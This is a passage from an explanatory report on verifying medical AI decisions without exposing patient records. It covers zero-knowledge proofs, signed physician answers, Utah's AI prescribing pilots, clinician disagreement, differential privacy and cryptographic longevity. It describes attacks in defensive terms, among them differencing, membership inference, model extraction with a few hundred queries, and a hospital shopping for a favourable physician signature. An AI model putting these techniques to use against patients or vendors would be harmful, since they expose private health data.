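| 100 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 110 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

This table has no all-zero row, so the claim is false. A dishonest prover can still try the following:

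1. It picks a row at random, say 101, and pretends that all three answers there were 0.
2. It runs the honest prover's program on record 101, using the false answers for that row and the real ones everywhere else.
3. The employer receives the program's messages and puts his own questions to the real physician.

A second table could be identical except that row 101 really is 000. The claim would then be true, and an honest prover would send the same messages. The employer can't tell the two tables apart unless he asks about row 101, so he risks either accepting a false claim or rejecting an honest worker. A reliable method must therefore lead him to ask about row 101, but to do that he has to know the secret, which is that the record is 101.

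With eight rows, he could ask about all of them. But a 100-bit record has about 10^30 possible versions, so he could not guess the right row and could learn it only from the prover's messages.

The theorem puts a number on the conflict. Let α be the chance that an honest claim fails, β the chance that a false claim passes, and ε the chance that the verifier can recover a record that passes the check. For records of *m* bits,

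α + β + ε ≥ (1 − 1/2^*m*)^(2^*m*)

The right-hand side is the probability that a random table has no all-zero row, which is 34% for three-bit records and more than 36% for long ones. At least one of the three errors must therefore be 12% or higher, but cryptographers want all three to be negligible.

The result holds even if the method only has to stop cheaters with realistic computing power and the verifier may spend much longer on the check than the program takes to run. It still holds if the verifier may also learn parts of the record, as long as he cannot recover all of it or find another record that would pass.

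### Would a second AI system help?

*Debate* is a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems argue opposite sides in front of a judge, and the method relies on at least one of them being honest. Earlier research found that some checks that would be slow with a single prover can be fast with debate, so it might seem to offer a way around the theorem.

Debate does not protect the record. If both systems have the record, the dishonest one can give it to the judge. If only the system defending the conclusion has it, the record must stay hidden from the opponent and the judge even if they cooperate. But an employer could run the opponent's program and also act as the judge. The debate would then become a proof with one prover and one verifier, which the theorem rules out. This argument assumes that the opponent's program runs in a realistic amount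 of time.

### Signing the answers

The dishonest prover succeeded because it could invent the physician's answers. Chiesa and colleagues prevent this by having the oracle return each answer *a* to a question *q* together with a signature:

*f̂*(*q*) = (*a*, *σ*), where *σ* = Sign(*sk*, (*q*, *a*))

Here *sk* is the physician's secret key. The check then works like this:

1. The AI system sends the physician its questions, including the relevant medical details.
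2. The physician answers and signs each question and answer as a pair.
3. The AI system runs the program with these answers. It keeps the record, the questions, the answers and the signatures to itself.
4. It gives the employer a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a record and a set of answers that make the program accept, and that every answer has a valid signature.

The employer never has to question the physician. A cheater who wanted to claim falsely that row 101 is all zeros would now need her signature on an answer she did not give. The method works for any oracle and any program of this kind if secure hash functions exist. Checking the proof takes much less time than running the program.

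The published version shows that the method is possible, but it is not built for speed. A false claim has up to a 75% chance of passing a single run, so the parties repeat the check. The chance that a false claim passes 100 runs in a row is below one in a trillion. Chiesa and colleagues expect that newer proof systems would make the method efficient.

In the anemia case, an obstetrician could judge whether the record meets the clinical criteria for anemia from blood loss and sign her answer. She could also notice that the hemoglobin fell just after a drip started, which the model had missed. If there is only one question, a full proof may be unnecessary, because she could check that the record matches the hospital's commitment and sign the statement "the record behind this commitment supports the diagnosis". The proof becomes useful when a conclusion combines several answers, perhaps from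 a physician, a laboratory and a model, and the questions would reveal private details.

### Is a physician like a random table?

A random oracle has no patterns, so even a million answers about other records would not help predict the next one. Physicians are far more predictable, and nearly all would agree that a woman with a hemoglobin of 6 after heavy bleeding has anemia. Where medicine has a clear rule, a vendor can write it as a formula and prove in the ordinary way that the decision follows it. The theorem matters for cases the rules do not settle, such as the woman whose blood had been diluted by a drip.

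The theorem also rules out only a method that works for every program and every oracle. Someone might still find a method for a particular kind of medical question by using patterns in physicians' answers. If a conclusion would hold despite a few wrong answers, one known approach lets the verifier check only a small sample of the questions. But Chiesa and colleagues point out that even one question can reveal the secret. A drug company that asks a laboratory whether its molecule binds to a target has to disclose the molecule.

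An insurer could instead test a physician or a model on invented records, which puts nobody's privacy at risk. That would show how good their judgments usually are, but not whether the judgment about this woman was right.

### Someone still has to read the record

With a signed oracle, the signer sees the record instead of the auditor. Chiesa and colleagues acknowledge that the signer also sees the questions. The signer must answer truthfully and protect both the key and the patient's details. This may be a good trade-off, since a physician who signs the answers already has a duty of confidentiality and has no financial stake in the bill. But the hospital chooses what to show her, and if it leaves out the page about the drip, she may sign a wrong answer in good faith.

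American health insurance already has a system built around a trusted outside reader. When an insurer refuses treatment on medical grounds and confirms its refusal after an internal appeal, most privately insured patients can ask for an *external review*:

1. The patient has four months to ask for the review.
2. The case goes to an accredited review organization. In many states a regulator assigns it. Employers that pay medical bills themselves usually contract with at least three organizations and rotate cases among them.
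3. The organization receives the patient's records and the insurer's reasons, and the patient can add evidence. A qualified clinician considers the case afresh.
4. The decision normally comes within 45 days, or within 72 hours if the case is urgent. It binds the insurer.

Medicare Advantage has a separate system, in which the plan itself has to forward a medical denial it has upheld to an independent reviewer.

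External review addresses medical soundness directly, and its rules cover who picks the physician, which the theorem leaves aside. Its main limit is that few denials reach it. People with plans from the federal insurance marketplace appeal fewer than 1% of denied claims even to the insurer, and few of those cases go on to an outside reviewer. California's version handles a few thousand cases a year, and well over half end with the patient getting the treatment, sometimes because the insurer reverses its denial before the reviewer decides. Like the appeal figures in *Lokken*, that share is weak evidence about the denials nobody contested.

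The process also does not hide the record from the insurer, which usually has it already. But a hospital and an insurer could use similar organizations for disputed bills. The reviewer would read the record, and the insurer would receive only a signed answer. Because each case would take a physician's time, they would probably have to limit this to a random sample and the largest claims.

### Utah's physicians behind the AI

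Utah is testing a different arrangement, in which physicians review an AI system closely at first and less closely later. Since January 2026, a system from Doctronic has handled requests to renew prescriptions written by a licensed provider. Patients prove their identity and photograph the old label or bottle, and the system checks a national prescription database.

The contract is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties had already signed in October 2025. Doctronic must report each month how many requests the system accepted and refused, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed. It also sends the state excerpts from a random sample of cases, with the patients' identities removed. These reports give the state some evidence of whether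 the decisions are medically sound without giving it the full records, but the company compiles that evidence.

In the first phase, a licensed practitioner has to authorize every request. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and, according to TechTarget, sent the other 28% to a physician. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewal recommendations. When the first reviewer wanted more information before approving, a second looked at the case. One or the other found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time.

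Out of 100 recommendations, the first physician approved 91, and the second would have approved about six of the remaining nine. The second physician saw only the cases that the first had held back, so nobody would have caught a mistake that the system and the first physician both made. The reviewers also knew what the system had recommended and reviewed the information it had gathered, so a drug allergy it never asked about might not have come up. Fierce Healthcare adds that the sample was small and that the physicians themselves reported the data.

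The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) addresses the problem of missing information by considering whether the system should need access to the patient's existing health record. In its slides, the State of Utah lists better access to records among the changes to the pilot. It also mentions an independent evaluation and says that clinicians agree with the system as often as they agree with each other. The office wrote on its page about the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that after about three months it had received no reports of serious safety incidents.

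The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the pilot in April, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The state declined to suspend it. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce pointed to the physician who reviews every decision in the first phase, but that answer no longer applies once the phase ends. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, warned that in designs like this human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

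A newer pilot shows how quickly that can happen. Since October 2026, Nolla Health's system has been able to issue first prescriptions for acne from a short list of skin treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterward up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. If the first 100 prescriptions contained no errors, the true error rate could still be almost 3%, because a system with that rate would have about a 5% chance of making no errors in 100 prescriptions. After 500 prescriptions without an error, the same reasoning gives a limit of about 0.6%. That may be acceptable for acne cream, but it would be a weak basis for letting a system prescribe riskier drugs on its own.

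Under the Doctronic contract, a prescription issued in a later phase could carry a physician's name even though no physician had considered it. Utah agreed not to discipline a provider merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal, if the provider relied on the AI system and did not deal with the patient directly.

### What if another physician would have said no?

A signature proves who gave an answer but can't show whether it was right. How much this matters depends on how often qualified people disagree, and recent evidence suggests that they often disagree about harm. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, asked ten people with clinical backgrounds to rate the same 50 errors by AI systems. Their agreement on whether an error could cause moderate or severe harm was 0.16 on the *kappa* scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect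 agreement.

For two reviewers, the formula is

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is how often they agree and *p*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance. If each calls 30% of cases harmful, they would agree by chance on 0.3² + 0.7² = 58% of cases. A kappa of 0.16 then means they agree on about 65%.

These 50 cases were harder than average because a first check had already flagged each as an error. In the main study, three reviewers rated each decision. Their agreement, on a similar scale, was 0.23 for the degree of harm, 0.28 for whether the decision was clinically valid, and 0.63 for whether the final diagnosis was acceptable. An insurer asking whether a patient had anemia can therefore expect a more consistent answer than a patient asking whether the advice put her at risk.

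Because physicians disagree, a hospital can also cheat without forging anything. Suppose 30% of obstetricians would support a doubtful diagnosis. If the hospital quietly asks five of them, the chance that at least one says yes is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, and the hospital can use that one signature in its proof. The theorem does not cover this, because its oracle always gives the same answer. The insurer would need either a neutral party to choose the physician, as external review is meant to provide, or agreement from a majority of three physicians. If three obstetricians were chosen at random, a majority would support the doubtful diagnosis only about 22% of the time.

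Replacing the physician with an AI judge would make the answers more uniform. The judge could run in a secure enclave that signs its answers, so that no person reads the record. But Chen and colleagues found that their AI judge rated 50% of decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% by the physicians' standard. Agreement between the two was low (kappa = 0.21), so the signed answers from such a judge would often differ from what physicians would have said.

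### Is a correct diagnosis enough?

Even a perfect check of the final diagnosis can miss dangerous advice given earlier in the case. Chen and colleagues developed an audit called ClinTraj to look for such advice by replaying 300 cases one stage at a time. At each stage, an AI system saw only the evidence available by then and had to recommend tests, treatment and what to do with the patient next, before giving a final diagnosis after the last stage.

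An AI judge scored every decision, and three people with clinical backgrounds also rated each decision in a sample of 300 complete runs. Senior physicians settled the larger disagreements. The reviewers knew the patient's actual diagnosis but had to judge each decision on the evidence available when the system made it. The table covers only runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis.

| Cases | Runs with a potentially unsafe decision | Runs with a clinically unacceptable decision |
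|---|---|---|
| 96 heart patients, Chinese hospital | 55.2% | 24.8% |
| 96 heart patients, American database | 76.2% | 51.0% |
| 108 teaching cases, several specialties | 39.6% | 24.3% |

"Potentially unsafe" means that following the advice could have caused moderate or severe harm. The estimates are rough. The first, for example, has a margin of about 12 percentage points either way. They also don't measure actual injury, because nobody treated patients on this advice and doctors would have caught some of the mistakes. Agreement about harm was low, so a different panel might have produced quite different percentages.

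The ranking of the systems is still informative. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which newer models have since overtaken, reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of its runs on the Chinese cases, but made a potentially unsafe decision in 35.2% of those successful runs. Gemma-3-27B got the diagnosis right more often than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but a larger share of its correct runs were unsafe. A hospital choosing between them by diagnostic accuracy alone would have picked the one with the riskier advice.

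The most common failure in the Chinese cases was leaving out something urgent, which made up 42% of the faults. Omissions are especially hard to audit. In our case, a model might correctly diagnose anemia at discharge after failing for twelve hours to suggest another blood test while the woman was still bleeding. Proofs of the diagnosis and of every earlier output would still be valid. To notice the missing test, a physician would have to read the record as it stood at each stage, which requires a log with a separate commitment for each stage. This kind of review is also a lot of work. Chen and colleagues needed 4,116 ratings for their 300 runs, almost 14 per run.

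They also tested what happens when a reviewer intervenes. At a system's first error, they either told it only that its decision had been rejected, or explained the problem and the right action. In 150 cases that clinicians rated, the bare rejection fixed the error 24.8% of the time and the explanation 73.6%. But within two stages, the system made a new, unrelated and potentially unsafe decision in 30.2% of cases after an explanation, compared with 19.7% after a bare rejection. One possible reason is that the system kept following the correction after new test results had made it out of date. An auditor who finds a physician's correction in the log should therefore read the next few decisions too.

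## What can an audit's results still give away?

A zero-knowledge proof hides everything except the statement it proves, but that statement can contain private information. If a hospital proves to an insurer that an approved cancer model returned "positive" for a named patient, the insurer learns that she probably has cancer. Published totals can also expose a single patient, and a model's answers can reveal whose records trained it or help a competitor copy it. Encrypted records that are safe today may become readable later.

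### Proving less

The hospital can often prove a statement that reveals less. Suppose the insurer pays for a scan if the patient has any of 12 conditions, one of which is cancer. The hospital can use a lookup to prove that the model's output is on the list of 12, rather than proving that it was "cancer". The insurer then learns only that the patient meets the coverage rule, which is all it needs to pay the bill.

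How much an audit result hides depends on the rule being checked. If the insurer covers a drug for only one kind of cancer, "meets the rule" also reveals the patient's diagnosis. If the hospital runs a model only on patients with a suspected tumor, the model's name reveals that suspicion.

Several proofs about the same patient can also reveal more together than any one of them does alone. An insurer that receives one proof that a patient's hemoglobin is below 9 and another that it is not below 8 knows that it is between 8 and 9. A missing proof can be informative too, because if a hospital proves every claim it can, the insurer can infer that any claim without a proof fails the rule. The hospital and the insurer should therefore agree in advance on one question for each type of claim.

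### One patient in two totals

In the earlier test at three hospitals, the sepsis model detected 65 of 95 true cases. Suppose one more patient joins the data and the auditor publishes an updated result of 66 of 96. Anyone who knows who joined can work out that she had sepsis and that the model detected it. A result of 65 of 96 would mean that the model missed her sepsis, and an unchanged 65 of 95 would mean that she did not have it.

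This attack is called *differencing*. Secure aggregation does not prevent it, because it hides each hospital's numbers but still produces exact totals. A proof that both totals are correct would only make the attacker more certain.

Many trusted research environments set a minimum group size, but this doesn't prevent differencing either, because counts of 65 and 66 are both far above a minimum of five or ten. All 22 participants interviewed by Kavianpour and colleagues acknowledged the risk of "jigsaw identification", in which someone combines enough released results to identify a patient. An auditor can reduce the risk by waiting until many patients have joined before publishing again.

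### Adding noise to the count

*Differential privacy* limits what anyone can learn about one person from a published result, whatever else they know. The auditor adds random noise so that the result would have been almost as likely without that person. A publishing method *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ by one person, and any set *S* of possible results,

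P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ *e*^ε × P(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*)

Before publishing a count, the auditor can add random noise *z*, drawn with a probability proportional to *e*^(−ε|*z*|). One patient changes the count by at most 1, which changes the probability of any published number by a factor of at most *e*^ε. The auditor chooses ε, and a smaller ε means more privacy and more noise.

If the auditor wants ε = 1 for the whole sepsis audit, each count gets ε = 0.5, because a patient whose sepsis the model detected adds 1 to both counts. The noise on each count then averages 2 in size and exceeds 6 about 5% of the time. A published count of 67 detected cases is 1.65 times as likely if the true count is 66 as if it is 65. For both counts together, the factor is at most 2.72. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the new patient had sepsis could therefore be at most 73% sure after reading the audit.

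Repeated audits weaken this protection because their ε values add up. After 12 monthly audits that include the same patient, the total ε is 12 and the factor could be as high as 163,000. The auditor has to set a limit on the total ε in advance and stop publishing results when the total reaches it.

The noise does the most damage to results for small groups. In this example, it happens to add 2 to the detected cases and subtract 2 from the true cases, both for all patients and for a small ethnic group:

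| Group | True result | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 65 of 95 (68.4%) | 67 of 93 (72.0%) |
| Small ethnic group | 4 of 8 (50%) | 6 of 6 (100%) |

The noise leaves the overall figure useful, but it makes a model that misses half the cases in the small group look perfect. Because the noise is the same size for every group, it distorts the results most for small groups, where a fairness audit most needs precision. Eight cases would be weak evidence even without noise. One solution is to combine data from several hospitals or years. If the model detected 400 cases out of 800, the same noise would change the result by less than half a percentage point. Another solution is to give a regulator the exact figures in confidence and publish only the noisy ones.

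The vendor should not draw the noise alone, because it could keep drawing until the result looked good. The vendor and the auditor could each contribute a random number, as the vendor and the customer do in ExpProof.

### Was this patient in the training data?

Models tend to give more confident answers about records they were trained on. In a *membership inference* attack, someone who already has a person's record submits it to the model and takes an unusually confident answer as a sign that the record was in the training data. If the vendor trained the model only on people with HIV, for example, a successful attack reveals that the person has HIV.

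Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, measured this risk for models that read chest X-rays. They trained 200 small classifiers on top of an existing image model, each using the X-rays of a random half of the patients. Each patient's X-rays were used to train exactly 100 classifiers, so the researchers could compare how those 100 scored the X-rays with how the other 100 did. The attack uses this difference to guess whether a particular classifier was trained on the patient's X-rays.

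| Classifier | AUROC for diagnosis | AUROC of the attack | Training patients' X-rays identified, with 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.772 | 0.694 | 2.9% |
| More complex | 0.766 | 0.907 | 12.4% |

The more complex classifier leaked far more and was no better at diagnosis. When the researchers trained it for 5 rounds instead of 30, the attack worked no better on it than on the simple one, and its diagnoses were about as accurate. Patients with unusual findings tended to be more exposed. These numbers are probably somewhat high, because the underlying image model was trained on the same collection of X-rays. A real attacker would also have to train many similar models.

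Other models leak much less. Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, attacked a language model that answers questions about health records. The attack had an AUROC of 0.54. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it identified about 1.5% of the training examples, compared with 1% for guessing.

A low average risk can hide a serious risk to some patients. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) found in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* that attacks could be almost perfect for individual patients even when they did little better than guessing overall. Underrepresented groups faced a higher risk, so the patients a fairness audit is meant to protect may also be the easiest to identify.

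Researchers disagree about how much membership inference matters in practice. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats* (2026) argues that it is a real threat only when the result is unequivocal, which is very rare. The threat depends partly on what the attacker already knows. Suppose 1,000 people out of a million are in the training data, and an attack correctly flags 12.4% of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 124 of the 1,000 and 999 others, so a flagged person would have only an 11% chance of being in the data. If the attacker started with a shortlist on which half the people were in the data, the chance would be 99%.

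The attacker also needs detailed information about the person. According to *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025), the attack would be far more worrying if it worked with much less information. An insurer may already have the record but could still learn something new, such as where the patient received care.

Vendors can attack their own models before releasing them. *Osler* (2026) reports such a test on a set of medical language models. The limit, set in advance, was that training on patient records could raise the attack's AUROC by no more than 0.05. The increase was 0.047 for the larger model and 0.025 for the smaller one, so both passed. The paper cautions that passing does not guarantee differential privacy, because the test covers only the attacks that were tried.

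A stronger defense is to apply differential privacy during training, by limiting how much each record can change the parameters and adding noise to the changes. MCML (2026), a German center for machine learning research, reports that Knolle's team recommends this, along with strict control of access to models and a check of each patient's risk before release. Xia and colleagues describe a system that lets a vendor prove, at each training step, that it limited each record's influence and added the promised noise. The system takes between 0.34 and 8.5 seconds per record for models with up to 11.2 million parameters.

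### Can a competitor copy the model?

*Model extraction* means copying a model by submitting many cases and training a new model on the answers. The simplest models are the easiest to copy. A logistic regression with *n* inputs calculates a probability *p* from

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *wₙxₙ*

If the vendor returns exact probabilities, each query gives the attacker one equation for the *n* weights and the constant *b*. An attacker could recover the logistic regression with 108 inputs described earlier with only 109 well-chosen queries. A zero-knowledge proof of each probability would not prevent this, because the probability is part of the statement being proved. If the vendor proved only whether the alarm should sound, each query would reveal much less.

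Vendors usually limit the number of queries, and some return only the most likely diagnosis. Raj, Swaika and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*, tested whether an attacker could still copy a model under both restrictions:

1. They chose a model that detects gallbladder cancer in ultrasound images, and ignored the fact that its parameters were public.
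2. They submitted 5,000 frames from public ultrasound videos and recorded only the model's top answer for each.
3. They trained new models on these answers, and also on thousands of frames they had not submitted.

The original model correctly classified 90% of the test images, and the best copy 77%. The copy still scored higher than the two radiologists, who got 70% and 68% in an earlier comparison. A competitor might find it a useful start, since it would save paying experts to label thousands of images.

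An audit can reveal as many of the model's answers as Raj and colleagues needed for their attack. An accuracy test can take 10,000 cases, twice the number they used, so a vendor has good reason to prove only the final score and keep the individual answers private.

Raj and colleagues also tested three defenses that slightly distort a model's answers. None worked consistently against every method of copying, and those that made the copy less accurate usually made the original less accurate too. Distortion also conflicts with auditing, because a vendor that must prove an answer came from the approved model cannot secretly change that answer.

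Explanations of a model's decisions can make the model easier to copy. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) cites several attacks that use them. In a logistic regression, a small change in one input changes the probability in proportion to that input's weight. An explanation that gives the exact effect for every input therefore reveals the relative sizes of the weights. Naming only the most important facts, without numbers, reveals less but is harder for a patient to check.

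Logging exact scores helps an auditor notice that a vendor has swapped models, but it also makes model extraction and membership inference easier. The hospital can commit to every exact score and reveal only the scores for the cases the auditor picks.

### How long does the secrecy last?

A patient's record can stay sensitive for the rest of her life, and her genome also contains information about her children. The cryptography that protects this data today may be broken within that time. The consequences depend on whether the break allows forgery or decryption.

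If someone finds a way to forge proofs, auditors have to stop accepting new proofs of that type. Old proofs can still be good evidence if a reliable outside timestamp shows that they existed before the forgery method was found. The private data behind them stays hidden unless the same flaw exposes it.

If a break allows decryption, anyone who copied an encrypted record years earlier can read it, and the hospital cannot undo this. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned in December 2026 that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

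Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) illustrates both kinds of weakness. It describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher. An attacker who completely broke a signature scheme could forge signatures, and one who broke a cipher could decrypt data. Neither attack in the paper affects systems in use.

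### Hiding data from unlimited computing power

Some proofs hide their data even from an attacker with unlimited computing power. Many use a *Pedersen commitment*, which hides a number *m* by combining it with a random number *r*. In simplified form, the commitment is

*c* = *m* + *s* × *r*

where *s* is a fixed number that nobody is supposed to know. Real systems do this calculation with points on an elliptic curve, which lets people make commitments without knowing *s*.

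Suppose *m* is 4, *r* is 12 and *s* is 5, so *c* is 64. An attacker who works out *s* still cannot tell what *m* was. It could have been 4 with *r* = 12 or 9 with *r* = 11, and with arithmetic modulo 97 every possible *m* has a matching *r*. But a dishonest hospital that knew *s* could commit to 4 and later claim that it had committed to 9. Unlimited computing power would therefore allow forgery but would not reveal the data. No commitment can rule out both forgery and disclosure against unlimited computing power, because if every record fits the commitment, someone with enough computing power can open it to a different record.

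Groth16, the proof system in the "AI doctor" design, also hides its data from an attacker with unlimited computing power, as long as the setup was honest. A large quantum computer could forge Groth16 proofs but could not extract a patient's record from an old one. Sumcheck proofs can hide data equally well if they use Pedersen commitments and enough masking.

Hash-based proof systems can also hide data from an attacker with unlimited computing power if the hash function behaves like a random table and the designer adds enough randomness. If the random number hashed with a record is much longer than the resulting fingerprint, almost any record could have produced that fingerprint with some random number. But some hash-based systems leave out the added randomness to save time, so a hash-based system is not necessarily zero-knowledge.

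The encryption that protects records in transit is secure only against attackers with limited computing power. The two sides usually agree on a key by exchanging messages, and an eavesdropper who records them could work out the key with enough computing power. This applies to records a hospital sends to an enclave, and can also apply to the masks in secure aggregation. Homomorphic encryption also assumes that the attacker's computing power is limited.

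### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Both plan to move their own systems to post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027.

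The statement does not name the affected algorithms or specify whether the weaknesses allow forgery, decryption or both, so readers cannot tell from it whether the weaknesses affect any of the proof systems described here. A hospital can still list where it uses older cryptography so it knows what to replace.

Anthropic and OpenAI say that these weaknesses are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattices, mathematical structures used in some post-quantum cryptography. Those papers may matter more for homomorphic encryption, which mostly relies on structured lattices. Matishak and Martin quote Anthropic as saying its results have no practical consequences for today's systems but "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". NIST (2026) assessed the research and remains confident in its own standards. That assessment does not cover homomorphic encryption, so a hospital that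 sends encrypted records to a vendor should ask how long the vendor keeps them.

An American executive order from June 2026 gives the government's most important systems until 2030 to move the keys that protect secret data to post-quantum cryptography, and until 2031 to move digital signatures. It makes sense for hospitals to move the keys first too, because they can replace signatures later, but encrypting a record again would not protect a copy that someone has already taken.
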